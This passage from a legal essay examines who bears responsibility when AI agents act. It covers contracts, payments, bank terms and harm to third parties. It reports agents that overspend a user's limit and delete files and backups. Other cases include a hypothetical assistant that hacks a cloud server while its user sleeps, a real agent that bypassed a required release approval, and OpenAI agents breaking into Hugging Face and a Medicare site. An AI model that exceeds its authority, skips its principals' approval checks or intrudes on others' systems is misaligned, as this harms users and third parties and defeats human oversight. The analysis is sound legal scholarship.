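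Kadaboina acknowledges that the agent writes its own evidence and that a malicious one could claim to understand a ban and then break it. He thinks such a false record would at least make bad faith easier to prove. He also notes that a language model may interpret the same terms differently from one occasion to the next, and recommends more predictable software for real use. "Proof of adherence" is too strong a name, because if an agent records that a search is allowed because "the data will be deleted afterwards", the entry doesn't show that anyone deleted the data. The scheme also concerns only the service's terms, so an agent could follow them all and still ignore its user's $400 limit.

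### Clicks, summaries and deleted files

A log can show that someone pressed "approve" at 14:01, but not that they understood the request, and people who answer many prompts often approve by habit. Recording how long the screen was open helps a little, because two seconds on a page of fare conditions is good evidence that the user didn't read them. A longer time, even ten minutes, proves very little, since the user may have been doing something else.

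Summaries written by the agent call for more caution than logs written by ordinary code. If Fowler had kept only Operator's message about his eggs, his record would have shown the wrong total. A notice should take the price and refund terms from the seller's receipt and use the agent only for any explanation. AP2 similarly requires that the receipts used to prevent duplicate purchases be protected from the agent's language model.

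Blycha and colleagues point out that current protocols can establish that an agent had technical authorisation, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted its authority. An accurate log might show that an agent used an employee's valid credentials to book a flight on the company's account, without showing whether the employee was allowed to delegate that decision.

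A record also can't reverse a deletion. A complete log of the deletions from Summer Yue's inbox might list each message's sender and subject, which would help her work out what she had lost. But it wouldn't contain the messages themselves unless someone had copied them. If the log is stored where the agent can delete files, it may be lost too. In the PocketOS case, the agent deleted the backups along with the database. A copy protects the user only if the agent can't access it with its credentials. The log can then help the user work out which version to restore.

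## Who is bound and who pays when an agent buys or agrees to something

The airline might have a binding contract with the user even if a complete log proves that the user never agreed to pay $430. This is because of attribution, a legal rule that treats a system's output as the act of a particular person, usually whoever was using the system. The rule can apply even if that person would have refused the deal.

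A user bound by the contract doesn't always bear the loss. They might owe the airline $430 and get some or all of it back from a card issuer or the company that provides the agent.

### Contracts that no person reviewed

Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999. Section 14 covers "electronic agents", meaning programs that start or answer a transaction without a person reviewing it. Two such programs can form a contract even if no one knew what the programs were doing or read the terms. A program can also form a contract with a person, such as a shopper who presses a button knowing it will complete an order. Other law determines the contract's terms.

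The user's AI agent and the airline's booking system could therefore make a contract with no human involved on either side, and the user couldn't escape it for that reason alone. But section 14 only makes such contracts possible. It has no rule for a program that goes beyond its user's instructions.

McDermott's *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts* (2024) describes a company's chatbot as a means of making contracts, much like a vending machine or a parking meter. The chatbot can bind the company if customers reasonably understand that the company has authorised it to do so. A link inviting customers with a problem order to chat with a "Customer Smart Assistant" might be enough.

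An airline could make a similar argument about a user's agent that books through the user's own account. But the comparison with a vending machine is weaker here, because the machine's owner chose the price it charges, while this agent exceeded the limit its user set.

### The United Nations model law

The Model Law on Automated Contracting, drafted by the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL, 2024), has no force in a country until that country enacts it. Article 5 resembles section 14 in that it stops a court from rejecting a contract solely because no person reviewed what the system did.

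Article 7 lets two parties agree on their own procedure for deciding who a system's act is attributed to. If they haven't agreed on one, the act is attributed to the person who "uses the system for that purpose". An unexpected outcome isn't enough by itself to prevent attribution.

A purchase made by a commercial AI agent could in theory belong to the traveller or to the company running the software. Under UNCITRAL's guide to the law, it belongs to whoever has the strongest link to it, based on factors such as who deployed the system, who controlled how it operated and who benefited. The company probably has more control over the agent's workings, but the traveller sent it to buy a ticket and gets the seat, so the purchase is most likely the traveller's. The traveller needn't have known about each step, and their actual state of mind is irrelevant.

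The drafters considered adding a rule on how to decide what a person intended when their system acted. One suggestion was to look at the system's design and the circumstances in which the person deployed it. Under that approach, a $400 limit would be good evidence that the user didn't intend to pay $430. The drafters left the matter to judges because national laws differ so much.

Article 7 of the UNCITRAL Model Law determines to whom an act is attributed, while other law determines what that person owes. The guide to the Model Law says it doesn't affect any claim the user may have against the company that supplied the system.

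Countries can also choose to enact Article 8, which protects users from some unexpected acts by their agents. The other party can't rely on an act if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. During the drafting, participants described unexpected acts as ones that would have led the user to refuse the contract or insist on fundamentally different terms.

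The table applies Article 8 to some versions of the flight example.

| What happened | Could the user reasonably have expected it? | Did the airline know, or should it have known? | Can the airline rely on the purchase? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent paid $430 in an ordinary-looking booking | Perhaps not | No | Yes |
| The agent told the airline about the $400 limit, then paid $430 | Perhaps not | Yes | Probably not |
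| The user had read about three similar overruns and changed nothing | Yes | No | Yes |
| The agent bought forty seats on one flight for the same passenger | No | Yes, because the order was plainly odd | No |

A $30 overrun may be too small to meet the first condition, although a user who might have to cancel could regard a non-refundable fare as a fundamentally different deal. The second condition is harder to meet, because the airline normally can't see the user's limit. Signed mandates can keep the limit private, but this makes Article 8 harder to use.

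### The European Law Institute's rules for consumers

The European Law Institute (ELI) is an independent body that drafts legal proposals. Its *Guiding Principles for Automated Decision-Making in the EU* (2022) attributed automated decisions to the system's operator. According to *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025), ELI's fellows adopted a more detailed set of rules for consumers on 15 April 2025. Both are proposals and bind nobody unless lawmakers adopt them.

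The European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025) explains that the rules deal separately with the consumer's contract with the assistant's supplier and the consumer's contract with the seller. In the flight example, the consumer has one contract with the company providing the agent and another with the airline.

Under Article 6, which covers control over the assistant, the supplier must either provide a confirmation or objection model or let consumers opt out entirely. A confirmation model requires the consumer to approve a contract, while an objection model gives the consumer a chance to reject it.

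If the agent asks the user to confirm the $430 ticket, the user can stop the purchase by doing nothing. Under the objection model, the user has to notice the message and respond to stop it. That is more acceptable for weekly groceries than for non-refundable flights, so a sensible supplier might use objection for the groceries and confirmation for the flights.

The assistant's acts normally count as the consumer's, but Article 22 limits this if the assistant departs from reasonable expectations. The European Law Institute describes the limit as a safeguard against malfunction and overreach. If a user asked for a flight under $400 and the assistant bought one for $430, the user could argue that this was overreach. The airline might reply that people who use shopping software should expect small mistakes, but that argument would be much less convincing for a $1,200 ticket.

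As the Institute summarises it, Article 22 depends on how the assistant behaved, while the UN's Article 8 also depends on what the other party knew or should have known. An airline could therefore lose a sale under the European rules even if it had no reason to doubt the booking. Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, asked about fairness to traders at the webinar and thought some liability rules might burden suppliers too heavily. Dirk Staudenmayer of the European Commission warned that some provisions might go too far.

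One reply that participants discussed is that suppliers are in the best position to avoid the risk. The company that built the agent, unlike the airline, can fix the fault that made it overspend. This is a good reason to make the supplier pay in the end, but it doesn't fully justify making the airline bear the loss first. The airline may have to spend more than $430 on lawyers to recover $430 from a software company. The European Law Institute's page for its *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts* lists suppliers' liability to third parties among the subjects covered, so the airline might have a rule to rely on.

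### When both sides are businesses

Businesses can agree on these questions beforehand. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), a working draft that the European Law Institute hasn't yet approved, offers clauses for doing so. Businesses can choose, for example, how to define an unexpected outcome.

Suppose a company's contract with an airline allows its software to buy fares of up to $600. The company sets its own agent a limit of $400, and the agent pays $430. The purchase isn't "unexpected" if the word means outside the contract's limits, but it is if the word means outside the company's own settings. A third definition, based on what the parties could reasonably expect, is easier to dispute. An airline would probably prefer the contract definition, because it can read the contract but not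 the company's settings.

The draft also offers a choice of consequences for an unexpected purchase. In one version, the purchase doesn't bind the company. In another, the company is bound unless it promptly notifies the airline that it doesn't accept the purchase. A company that reviewed its agents' purchases only once a month could easily do this too late. In a third version, the company can object so that the two sides can review the purchase together, but it is released only if both agree.

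### When the agent clicks "I agree"

Suppose the agent finds a seat for $380 on a booking site that requires an account. To create one, it clicks "I agree" on terms that include a membership costing $15 a month after a free first week, and a clause sending disputes to arbitration instead of court. The ticket is within the user's limit, but the user doesn't know about the membership.

Under Section 14, such a contract can exist even though no person read it, and an attribution rule could treat the click as the user's. But the user might not be bound under the law of agency. Courts have held that a human agent sent to do one job had no authority to accept an arbitration clause while doing it, and an instruction to book a flight doesn't obviously cover a monthly membership.

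*Building Responsible AI Agents*, by Melcher, Culp and Harned, suggests that an agent could pause and show the user the terms before accepting them, or at least log the terms it accepted and show them to the user afterwards.

If the agent pauses before accepting, the user can refuse the membership and perhaps pay $395 elsewhere. If it only logs what it did, the user finds out after the site already has an apparent acceptance. They can still cancel before the first $15 charge if they see the log within the week. The arbitration clause may be harder to get rid of, since cancelling a membership doesn't necessarily release someone from the terms that came with it. A log can help the user limit the damage, but it doesn't mean they had consented when the agent clicked.

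A log may be enough for the developer's main purpose. Melcher and colleagues explain that platforms want their terms to bind human users. If an agent can't bind its user, the platform may block the agent or hold its developer directly liable for unauthorised access. A developer who keeps a log can at least show the platform which terms the agent accepted. But the log does little to help a user who never saw it and learns about the $15 charge from their bank statement.

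Even when an agent pauses, the user may accept the terms without reading them. Kadaboina's earlier system for logging customers' acceptance blocked a session and displayed the new terms if the customer hadn't accepted the latest version, but displaying terms doesn't make people read them. If an agent paused for every set of terms, users would probably click accept by reflex each time.

It would make more sense for an agent to pause only for clauses that cost money, give away data or limit the user's legal rights. Software can read forty pages of terms in seconds, so an agent could show the user just the membership fee and the arbitration clause. *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, by lawyers at the firm Goodwin, recommends alerting users to unfavourable terms before a purchase. It also acknowledges that making users review the terms every time is safer but makes the product less attractive.

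Some terms forbid agents altogether, in which case clicking "I agree" could immediately put the user in breach of contract. The Blaze (2026) reports that United Airlines has blocked unauthorised agents from booking flights, and that Amazon and Kohl's have blocked agents made by other companies. Users often can't tell how their agent treats such restrictions. Kadaboina cites a 2025 survey of 30 agents in which only six had an explicit statement that their crawlers respect robots.txt, a file specifying which parts of a website automated visitors may access. Sixteen had no clear statement about web exclusions.

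### Why a bank may call the payment authorised

A user who disputes the $430 charge will usually go to their bank or card issuer first. They will say they didn't authorise this purchase, but in payment law it can count as authorised merely because they gave somebody the means to pay.

In the United States, the result depends on how the agent paid. Goodwin sets out three sets of rules.

Regulation E, under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, covers electronic transfers from a consumer's bank account, such as debit card payments. If the consumer gave an agent the credentials to make payments, the agent's transfers are presumed authorised, even when it exceeded its instructions. The main way to end that presumption is to notify the bank that the agent may no longer make payments. If a user types "stop" into the agent's chat window but nobody tells the bank, the bank can still treat a later payment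 as authorised.

The rule is harsh, but the bank sees valid credentials and a request for $430 and cannot know about the $400 limit. If it had to refund every purchase that broke a private instruction, customers could reverse unwanted purchases by claiming to have given instructions they never gave. But the user chose the agent and decided what it could access.

For a consumer's credit card, Regulation Z, under the Truth in Lending Act, treats a payment as authorised if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. The agent lacked actual authority to pay $430, but a user who deliberately saved a card for the agent may have given it apparent authority. Goodwin thinks the standard arguably covers an agent that exceeds its limits.

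Consumers who pay by credit card can also dispute charges for goods or services that they didn't accept, or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. But here the airline will deliver exactly what it sold, a seat for $430, and the broken agreement was between the user and the agent. A user who rejects the ticket at once and doesn't fly might argue that they never accepted it, but someone who takes the flight has a very weak case.

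If the dispute succeeds, the issuer credits the customer, and in practice the airline bears the loss. It would lose the whole $430, although the customer complained about $30 and the refund terms. Goodwin warns that customers who merely regret a purchase have a reason to describe it as a failure of acceptance or delivery. A payment processor may penalize a seller that loses too many disputes, or stop serving it.

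**Wire transfers and commercial payments.** Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which all 50 states have adopted in much the same form, applies if a business pays from its company account or if anyone pays by wire. The bank and its customer can agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure. If the bank follows it in good faith, the payment generally binds the customer even if nobody authorised it. A small company whose agent had access to the payment system and passed every security check would probably be bound by the $430 payment, whatever it had told the agent.

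Kiplinger suggests that consumers limit the damage by giving an agent a separate account with a limited balance. If that account held $400 and the bank refused overdrafts, the $430 payment would fail. The limit wouldn't prevent the agent from buying a $390 ticket to the wrong city, but it works even if the agent misunderstands its instructions.

### The separate claim against the provider

A user who loses a dispute with the bank may still have a claim against the company that provides the agent, because the bank may have followed its own rules while the agent broke the user's instruction. Goodwin describes disputes with the bank as largely settled. Disputes with the agent's provider depend on the facts of each case, including what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist.

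A user who set an explicit limit of $400 has a fairly strong claim if the agent exceeds it. A complaint about something the user never mentioned is harder to make. In an example from Goodwin, an agent books a connecting flight that meets every stated condition but leaves one hour to clear customs and check the bags in again. The user could say that any sensible request for a ticket includes being able to use it. The provider could say that it followed the settings the user chose, and that nobody can list every condition beforehand. The user seems to have the better argument, since a person booking for a friend would see the problem at once.

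The amount of the claim isn't necessarily $30 either. It depends on what would have happened if the agent had obeyed.

- If the user would have paid the full $400 for the same seat, the loss is $30.
- If a comparable seat was on sale for $380, the loss is $50.
- If the user would have stayed at home because no fare was under $400, and the trip is worth only $200 to them, they lose $230 by keeping the ticket.
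- If they can neither use nor return it, they lose the whole $430.

A court might not accept all of these calculations, and the provider's terms may limit what a customer can claim. Small sums are also hardly worth a lawsuit. In practice, many users will have to rely on the provider's refund policy, if it has one.

### Card networks

Card networks have begun to set their own rules for payments by agents. According to Goodwin, Visa requires providers to register with the network, verify and authenticate the user's instruction, enforce controls that match what the user delegated, and keep records of each transaction.

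If the user set a $400 limit, a control set to the same amount would block the $430 payment. The rules help less once a bad payment has gone through. A provider that follows them will probably avoid fines from the network, but customers can still sue it for breaking its contract or exceeding its authority. If the provider recorded the limit and ignored it, its own records would help to prove the claim.

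On 14 April 2026, American Express announced that it would cover some losses from mistaken purchases by registered agents (Fortune, 2026). American Express' *The next generation of commerce* (2026) sets out conditions for its US credit cards. The agent must be registered and connected to the company's system, and it must send American Express a statement of the purchase that the customer has authenticated. The customer must first try to return the purchase, if a return is possible.

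Suppose the authenticated statement was "a flight under $400". The $430 ticket breaks that limit, so the user could claim the whole fare, not just the extra $30, plus other reasonable charges that resulted directly from the mistake. A user who asked for the "best" flight, or who said "book whatever is sensible", might get nothing, because American Express may reject claims when the customer's intent is subjective or impossible to verify. If the agent had turned "under $400" into a $450 limit and the user had approved it without noticing, the ticket would match the authenticated statement and there would be no error to claim for.

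Kiplinger calls American Express the only credit card provider offering protection against incorrect purchases by AI. On its own page, American Express still describes the protection as forthcoming, with full terms to follow. Anyone choosing a card for this protection should check that it has started and that it covers their agent.

### Bank terms

Banks have been changing their customer agreements. The Blaze reports that Wells Fargo and Citi make customers who give agents access to their accounts responsible for the agents' mistakes, though Wells Fargo's own wording is slightly narrower.

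Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026, effective 21 May) covers representatives whom a customer allows to use an account. It treats all their transactions as authorised, "including those you did not want or intend", and makes the customer solely responsible for them unless the law forbids it. This treatment ends once the customer has told the bank that the representative no longer has authority and the bank has had a reasonable chance to act. But the agreement defines a representative as a person, so it is doubtful whether an AI agent counts.

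Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) summarises the next version, which takes effect on 24 November and addresses AI directly. If a customer uses another company's AI tool to access the bank's services, the bank may treat the tool's requests as if they came from the customer. The customer is also responsible for managing the tool's access, and the bank can block some tools. This would usually leave the customer with the loss on a payment made through the bank's website or app. These terms are still less sweeping than a promise to accept responsibility for every mistake an agent makes.

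The change might not affect the $430 ticket, because the agent may have paid with a card saved on the airline's website without sending a request through the bank's online service. In that case, the card's own rules would matter more. Wells Fargo promises that customers won't be responsible for unauthorised card transactions they report promptly, but this helps only if the bank accepts that the purchase was unauthorised.

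Customers consent to these terms by conduct. Wells Fargo tells them they needn't do anything, and that the new agreement applies if they keep using the services after 24 November. A customer could therefore be bound by the rule about AI tools without reading it. If their agent logs in on 25 November, the bank might even argue that the agent's use counts as the customer's, and so that the agent accepted the rule on the customer's behalf.

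### Who bears the cost of the $430 ticket

Several of these rules can apply to one purchase. The airline might have a valid contract with the user, and the bank might be right to take the payment, but the provider might still owe the user $30. The table assumes that the user asked for a fare under $400 and never approved this ticket, and that the airline saw an ordinary booking and refuses a refund.

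| Rule | Who bears the cost to begin with | What could change this |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, section 14 | Not decided, since the section only allows the contract to exist | Attribution, agency and contract law |
| UNCITRAL, Article 7 | The user owes the airline the whole fare | A different procedure agreed with the airline |
| UNCITRAL, Article 8, where enacted | The user, for the whole fare | The airline loses the fare if the user couldn't reasonably have expected the purchase and the airline knew, or should have known, that they didn't expect it |
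| European Law Institute, Article 22, if adopted | The user, if the purchase was within reasonable expectations | The airline may lose the whole fare if it wasn't, and may then have a claim against the supplier |
| Regulation E | The user, for the whole fare | The bank, if the user had already told it that the agent could no longer pay |
| Regulation Z | The user, if the agent had apparent authority | The airline, for the whole fare, if the user successfully disputes the ticket as not accepted or not delivered as agreed |
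| UCC Article 4A, for a business account or a wire | The customer, for the whole payment | The bank may have to bear it if it didn't follow the agreed security procedure |
| Visa's requirements | Nobody, if the provider's controls block the payment | If the payment goes through, the other rules decide |
| Wells Fargo's terms from 24 November 2026 | The user, if the agent paid through the bank's online services | Any law that overrides the terms |
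| American Express's protection, once available | American Express, for the whole fare and related charges | The user, if the agent isn't registered or the request was too subjective to verify |
| The user's claim against the provider | The provider, for $30 or more, if the user can prove the limit and the loss | The user, if the provider's terms validly exclude the claim |

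## Who answers for harm to others

The airline in the flight example chose to sell a ticket and was paid, but an agent can also harm people who never dealt with its user. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), works through a hypothetical case of this kind with more than twenty members of the country's legal community.

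In the case, Alice uses a personal assistant agent from Company Y. She gives it a link to a document, stored with a cloud company, Z, that contains her name, phone number and card details. Whenever she sets a new task, she tells the agent to ask her before it does anything sensitive or high-impact. One day she asks it to sign her up for a popular class that opens at midnight, but Z's service is down for maintenance at that time. The agent hacks into Z's servers to get her details. The hack prolongs the outage and exposes other customers' documents, and some of those customers lose money to identity thieves. The agent's written reasoning shows that it considered the hack high-impact and would normally have consulted Alice, but went ahead because she was asleep and the class might fill up.

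If the agent had woken Alice, she could have prevented the harm by saying no. If she had said yes, she would have shared the blame, and the hack would still have wronged Z and its customers, because she had no right to let anyone into their servers or documents.

### Who could have prevented the hack

The working group began with what each party controlled. The last column below applies its discussion of foreseeability to the case.

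| Party | What it controlled | What it could foresee |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, safety tests and limits on the model's behaviour | That a model may break rules when something blocks its task, though not this class or this outage |
| Company Y | The agent's tools, built-in instructions and approval checks | That services fail, users sleep and the agent may look for another way in |
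| Alice | The task, the data she shared and her own instructions | That the agent might miss the class or book the wrong one, but hardly that it would attack a server |
| Cloud company Z | Its security and maintenance | That outsiders may attack it, though perhaps not a customer's assistant |

The software that carried out the agent's clicks came from another company and worked correctly. The group considered treating Alice as a deployer, a party that puts an agent to work for its own purposes, because she set the agent's goals and limits. It decided to keep her classified as a user. If she had been using the agent at work, her employer would have been the deployer and would have controlled the agent's permissions and how it was supervised.

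Company Y seems to have had the best opportunity to prevent the hack. Alice had already told the agent to ask first, and Y could have enforced her instruction with a check the model couldn't skip. Even that might not have been enough. The group heard about a real agent that fixed a fault in a company's software and needed the head of engineering to approve the release. He was off work in another time zone, so the agent found a workaround and released the fix without his approval. A company in Y's position therefore needs to limit what its agent can do while waiting, as well as requiring it to wait.

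Courts usually ask whether a defendant could foresee the type of harm, not how it came about. In an example from the paper, a company using a trading agent can foresee financial losses even if it would never expect the agent to steal from other people's accounts. Whether Y could foresee the harm to Z may therefore depend on how broadly a court describes that harm. Lost service and leaked data are familiar risks of software with access to the web, but a cyberattack by a booking assistant sounds far-fetched.

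When the paper came out in May 2026, hacking might still have seemed a bizarre way to finish an errand. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an article by the US law firm Dickinson Wright, quotes OpenAI's explanation that models were "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". Developers who sell capable agents after that can hardly claim to be surprised when one hacks its way past an obstacle, though Alice might still be surprised. Some members of the group argued more broadly that companies can foresee unpredictable behaviour in general, because everyone knows agents behave unpredictably. That argument goes too far, since it would make almost any harm foreseeable.

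### How approval changes blame

Now suppose Alice is awake and the agent sends her this message: "Z's server is down. I can break in through a security flaw and get your details. Shall I?" If she taps "yes", she has chosen the break-in and deserves much of the blame for it. She didn't choose to expose other people's documents, but anyone who approves a break-in at a company that stores documents should expect that kind of harm.

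Alice's approval doesn't excuse Company Y, because an agent that offers to commit a crime and then commits it on request lacks a basic safeguard. Alice can deserve a great deal of blame without Y deserving any less. Compensation, however, covers a single loss, which a court may have to divide between them.

Alice is in a much better position if the message said only "Document unavailable. Use alternative access method?" Her tap helped cause the hack, but it doesn't show that she chose to hack anything, since she might reasonably have thought the agent would look for another copy. The working group suggested judging someone like Alice by the standard of a "reasonable non-technical user". A professional who manages servers might be at fault for approving the same message without asking what it meant. Company Y wrote the message, and it can't rely much on a tap as a safeguard, because Anthropic's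 testers approved most dangerous commands even when the command was on the screen.

A third version of Alice says, "Do whatever it takes to get me into the class, and don't wake me." People say this to human assistants without meaning that they should break into an office. But by telling the agent not to wake her, Alice removed a safeguard that protected other people as well as herself, so she may have been careless. How careless depends on what she knew. If she had read in a report that the agent broke through a login page a month earlier, she knowingly risked other people's property. If it had only ever booked restaurants for her, she had little reason to expect anything worse than a bad booking.

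Finally, suppose Alice slept through everything, read the log at breakfast and went to the class. She can't be to blame for a hack she didn't know about at the time. If a human assistant had done it on her behalf, she might have ratified it by knowingly keeping the place, but it is uncertain whether anyone can ratify the acts of software. Giving up the place wouldn't compensate Z.

Her other duties seem more important. She should stop the agent, warn Y and Z, and keep the log. If she says nothing while the documents remain public, and thieves use them a week later, she shares the blame for harm a warning could have prevented. If she later gives the same agent the same access and a similar task, she can no longer say she had no idea what it might do.

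### Blame without control

In the Singapore case, Company Y warns in its terms of use that the agent may take unexpected actions, and the terms make users responsible for those actions. The user had tried to require her approval, but under those terms she would still be responsible for what the agent did without it.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this sort of arrangement a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, a human operator with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the company behind it. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the crew lost control. She argues that attention to the pilots' mistakes can obscure automation's part in them.

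Approval prompts can put a person in the same position. A commentary from Singapore Law Watch compares an employee who oversees 10 AI decisions a day with one who oversees 10,000. In an eight-hour day, the first has 48 minutes for each decision and the second has less than three seconds. An employer could say that a human supervised every decision in both cases, but the second employee couldn't have checked them, and that employee's name would still be on the approval if one caused a disaster.

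One reply is that people who delegate tasks take on duties. Alice chose to use an agent, and she benefits when it works. Some members of the Singapore group argued similarly that how much autonomy an agent has is partly a choice, and that those who allow more of it may be accepting the risk of unintended behaviour. If users never had to answer for anything, they would also have less reason to be careful about the access they grant.

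The reply is right, but it doesn't justify holding Alice responsible for the hack. Someone who delegates should choose a suitable task, share only the data it needs, and act on warnings. Alice did most of this. Expecting her to watch the agent all night would be unreasonable, as the group recognised when it worried about the burden of constant monitoring. The duty to supervise belongs first to whoever decided how much supervision there would be. An employee who has to approve 10,000 decisions a day usually didn't choose the agent or set the number, so the employer should answer for most of what goes wrong, though the employee might still be to blame for ignoring an alarm.

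### An agent in a Medicare website

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents released in parliament. The agent was an internal one, without the safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It was researching medical spending and had already failed to get non-public data from another agency. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it found that it could run commands on the Medicare server through the public reporting page without a password. It read parts of internal files, obtained a list of others and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records.

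OpenAI set the task, built the model and ran the agent, so it was the user, deployer and developer at once, and there was no outside user to share the blame. The company said that "our models took actions we did not intend" (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). That may reduce its blame, since a deliberate break-in would be worse. But OpenAI's intent has no effect on whether the entry was permissible, because only the Australian government could have given permission.

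The government had let anyone ask for statistics through a public page, but that permission didn't cover running commands on the server. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese says that blocks on the site were telling the agent "no" and that it found a way around them. An agent that meets a block has learned something about what the owner allows, even if the block has a technical flaw.

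The government's silence afterwards wasn't tacit consent either, because it didn't know about the break-in. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of agent runs. OpenAI notified Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, about a month later, on 10 September, by writing to an email address for security tips from the public. Staff didn't see the message until almost 36 hours later, 84 days after the break-in.

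Ministers described the impact as minor. That is a good reason for a smaller penalty, but it does not change whether there was an intrusion. *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a summary by the news aggregator HeadTopics, reports that the federal police told a parliamentary inquiry they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

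### When the platform objects and the user doesn't

A dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity is a harder case, because the users have Amazon accounts and want the agent to use them. Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an agent that can log in to a person's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon told Perplexity to stop, then sued it in November 2025. Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* reports Amazon's allegation that Comet's agent disguised itself as an ordinary Chrome browser.

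Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US federal law against hacking, which prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. In March 2026, a federal judge in California temporarily barred Perplexity's AI shopping agent from Amazon. On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals overturned the ban. As The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* explains, the court thought Amazon was unlikely to prove its claim, because Perplexity's users were the ones who "accessed" Amazon, with the agent's help. The court also considered the public interest and said the ban "would impair consumer choice", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

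Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the August decision (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but on 10 September the court left it in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). So the agent may shop on Amazon for now, but the lawsuit continues in the trial court.

The court's point was about who was accessing Amazon's computers. It did not hold that a customer can consent on Amazon's behalf. On this view, a person who sends an agent to Amazon is visiting Amazon with a tool. Amazon might still have a complaint against customers who break its terms, and it can close their accounts or try to block the tool. Both sides have reasonable interests. Customers want to choose how they shop, while Amazon says the agent creates security risks on a service it has to run.

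The decision wouldn't help Company Y much. The Ninth Circuit relied on the fact that Comet needs a user's direction to use Amazon. Alice directed her agent to book a class and let it open one document, but she never directed it to break into Z's servers. It would be odd to say that she used a tool to hack the servers while she was asleep. But it is also hard to say that Y intentionally accessed them, since nobody at the company knew about it. A law that depends on a person's intentional access may therefore not apply to anyone involved.

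### Claims against the company behind the agent

Companies have tried to avoid responsibility by blaming the software. The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* recounts the case of Jake Moffatt, who in 2022 asked Air Canada's chatbot about discounts for bereaved travellers. It told him, wrongly, that he could book at full price and claim the discount within 90 days. When he took the airline to a tribunal in British Columbia, Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for what it told people. The tribunal rejected this "remarkable submission" because the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and Air Canada had to pay.

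*Moffatt v. Air Canada* is a good answer to the claim that nobody is responsible when software acts, but it doesn't establish who is responsible to a stranger. Moffatt was a customer who relied on information from the airline's website, whereas Z and its customers had no dealings with Company Y.

They would probably have to sue for negligence, which means showing that Y owed them a duty of care, fell short of it, and so caused a loss that wasn't too remote. The duty is hard to establish, because if Y owed one to Z, it might owe one to everyone with a computer on the internet. Members of the Singapore group who favoured a duty could point out that software companies intend their products to be used on a huge scale, and that people already expect them to fix security flaws.

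Z would also have difficulty proving its case, because the cause could lie in the model's training, in the way Y built the agent or in Alice's instructions, and the companies hold most of the evidence. The agent's written reasoning suggests that a better instruction from Alice would have made no difference, because the agent set aside the one she gave. But a model's written reasoning doesn't always accurately describe how it reached a decision. If every party took reasonable care and the hack happened anyway, a negligence claim fails and Z bears its own loss.

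Strict liability would avoid this result by making a company pay for the harm its agent causes even if the company wasn't at fault. One scheme the group discussed would let victims claim from any of several companies, such as the model developer and Company Y, which could then argue over their shares. This helps victims because they don't have to work out what went wrong inside the software. The group worried that liability might have no clear limit, and considered restricting it to high-risk uses or capping the amount.

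Strict liability still gives companies a reason to test their agents. Another objection, from The Business Times, is that companies lose this incentive if a careful company and a careless one would pay the same, but careful companies have fewer accidents to pay for. Suppose an agent has a 3% chance each year of causing $10 million in harm, and that testing costs $100,000 and lowers the chance to 1%. Testing then cuts the expected cost of claims from $300,000 to $100,000, so the company spends $100,000 to save $200,000. The objection has more force for users, who might take less care if someone else always paid.

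### Contracts that make the customer responsible

Providers can try to pass their liability to customers by contract. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the biggest builders of AI agents has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" if its AI makes a mistake. Such a clause can decide whether the provider or its customer pays, but it doesn't bind anyone else.

Suppose a business uses an agent that hacks a third party, Z, and causes a loss of $100,000, and a court holds the provider 70% responsible and the business 30%. Z never agreed to the provider's terms, so those terms shouldn't stop Z from claiming $70,000 from the provider. The provider may then try to recover that sum from the business. If the contract includes an indemnity, meaning a promise to reimburse the provider, the business could end up paying the whole $100,000. If the contract only stops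 the business from suing the provider, the business pays $30,000. Before accepting a clause that makes it "solely responsible", a business should find out which of these it is agreeing to.

Some responsibility belongs with business customers, since they choose the task, the data and the amount of supervision. But they can't retrain the model, so a clause that makes them answer for its faults blames them for something they have little control over. Large customers may negotiate, while small ones and consumers mostly have to accept the terms or go without. Singapore's Unfair Contract Terms Act limits some disclaimers. The working group left the question of how far such clauses should go for further study, but said that developers shouldn't use sweeping disclaimers to avoid responsibility.

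### New laws on hacking by agents

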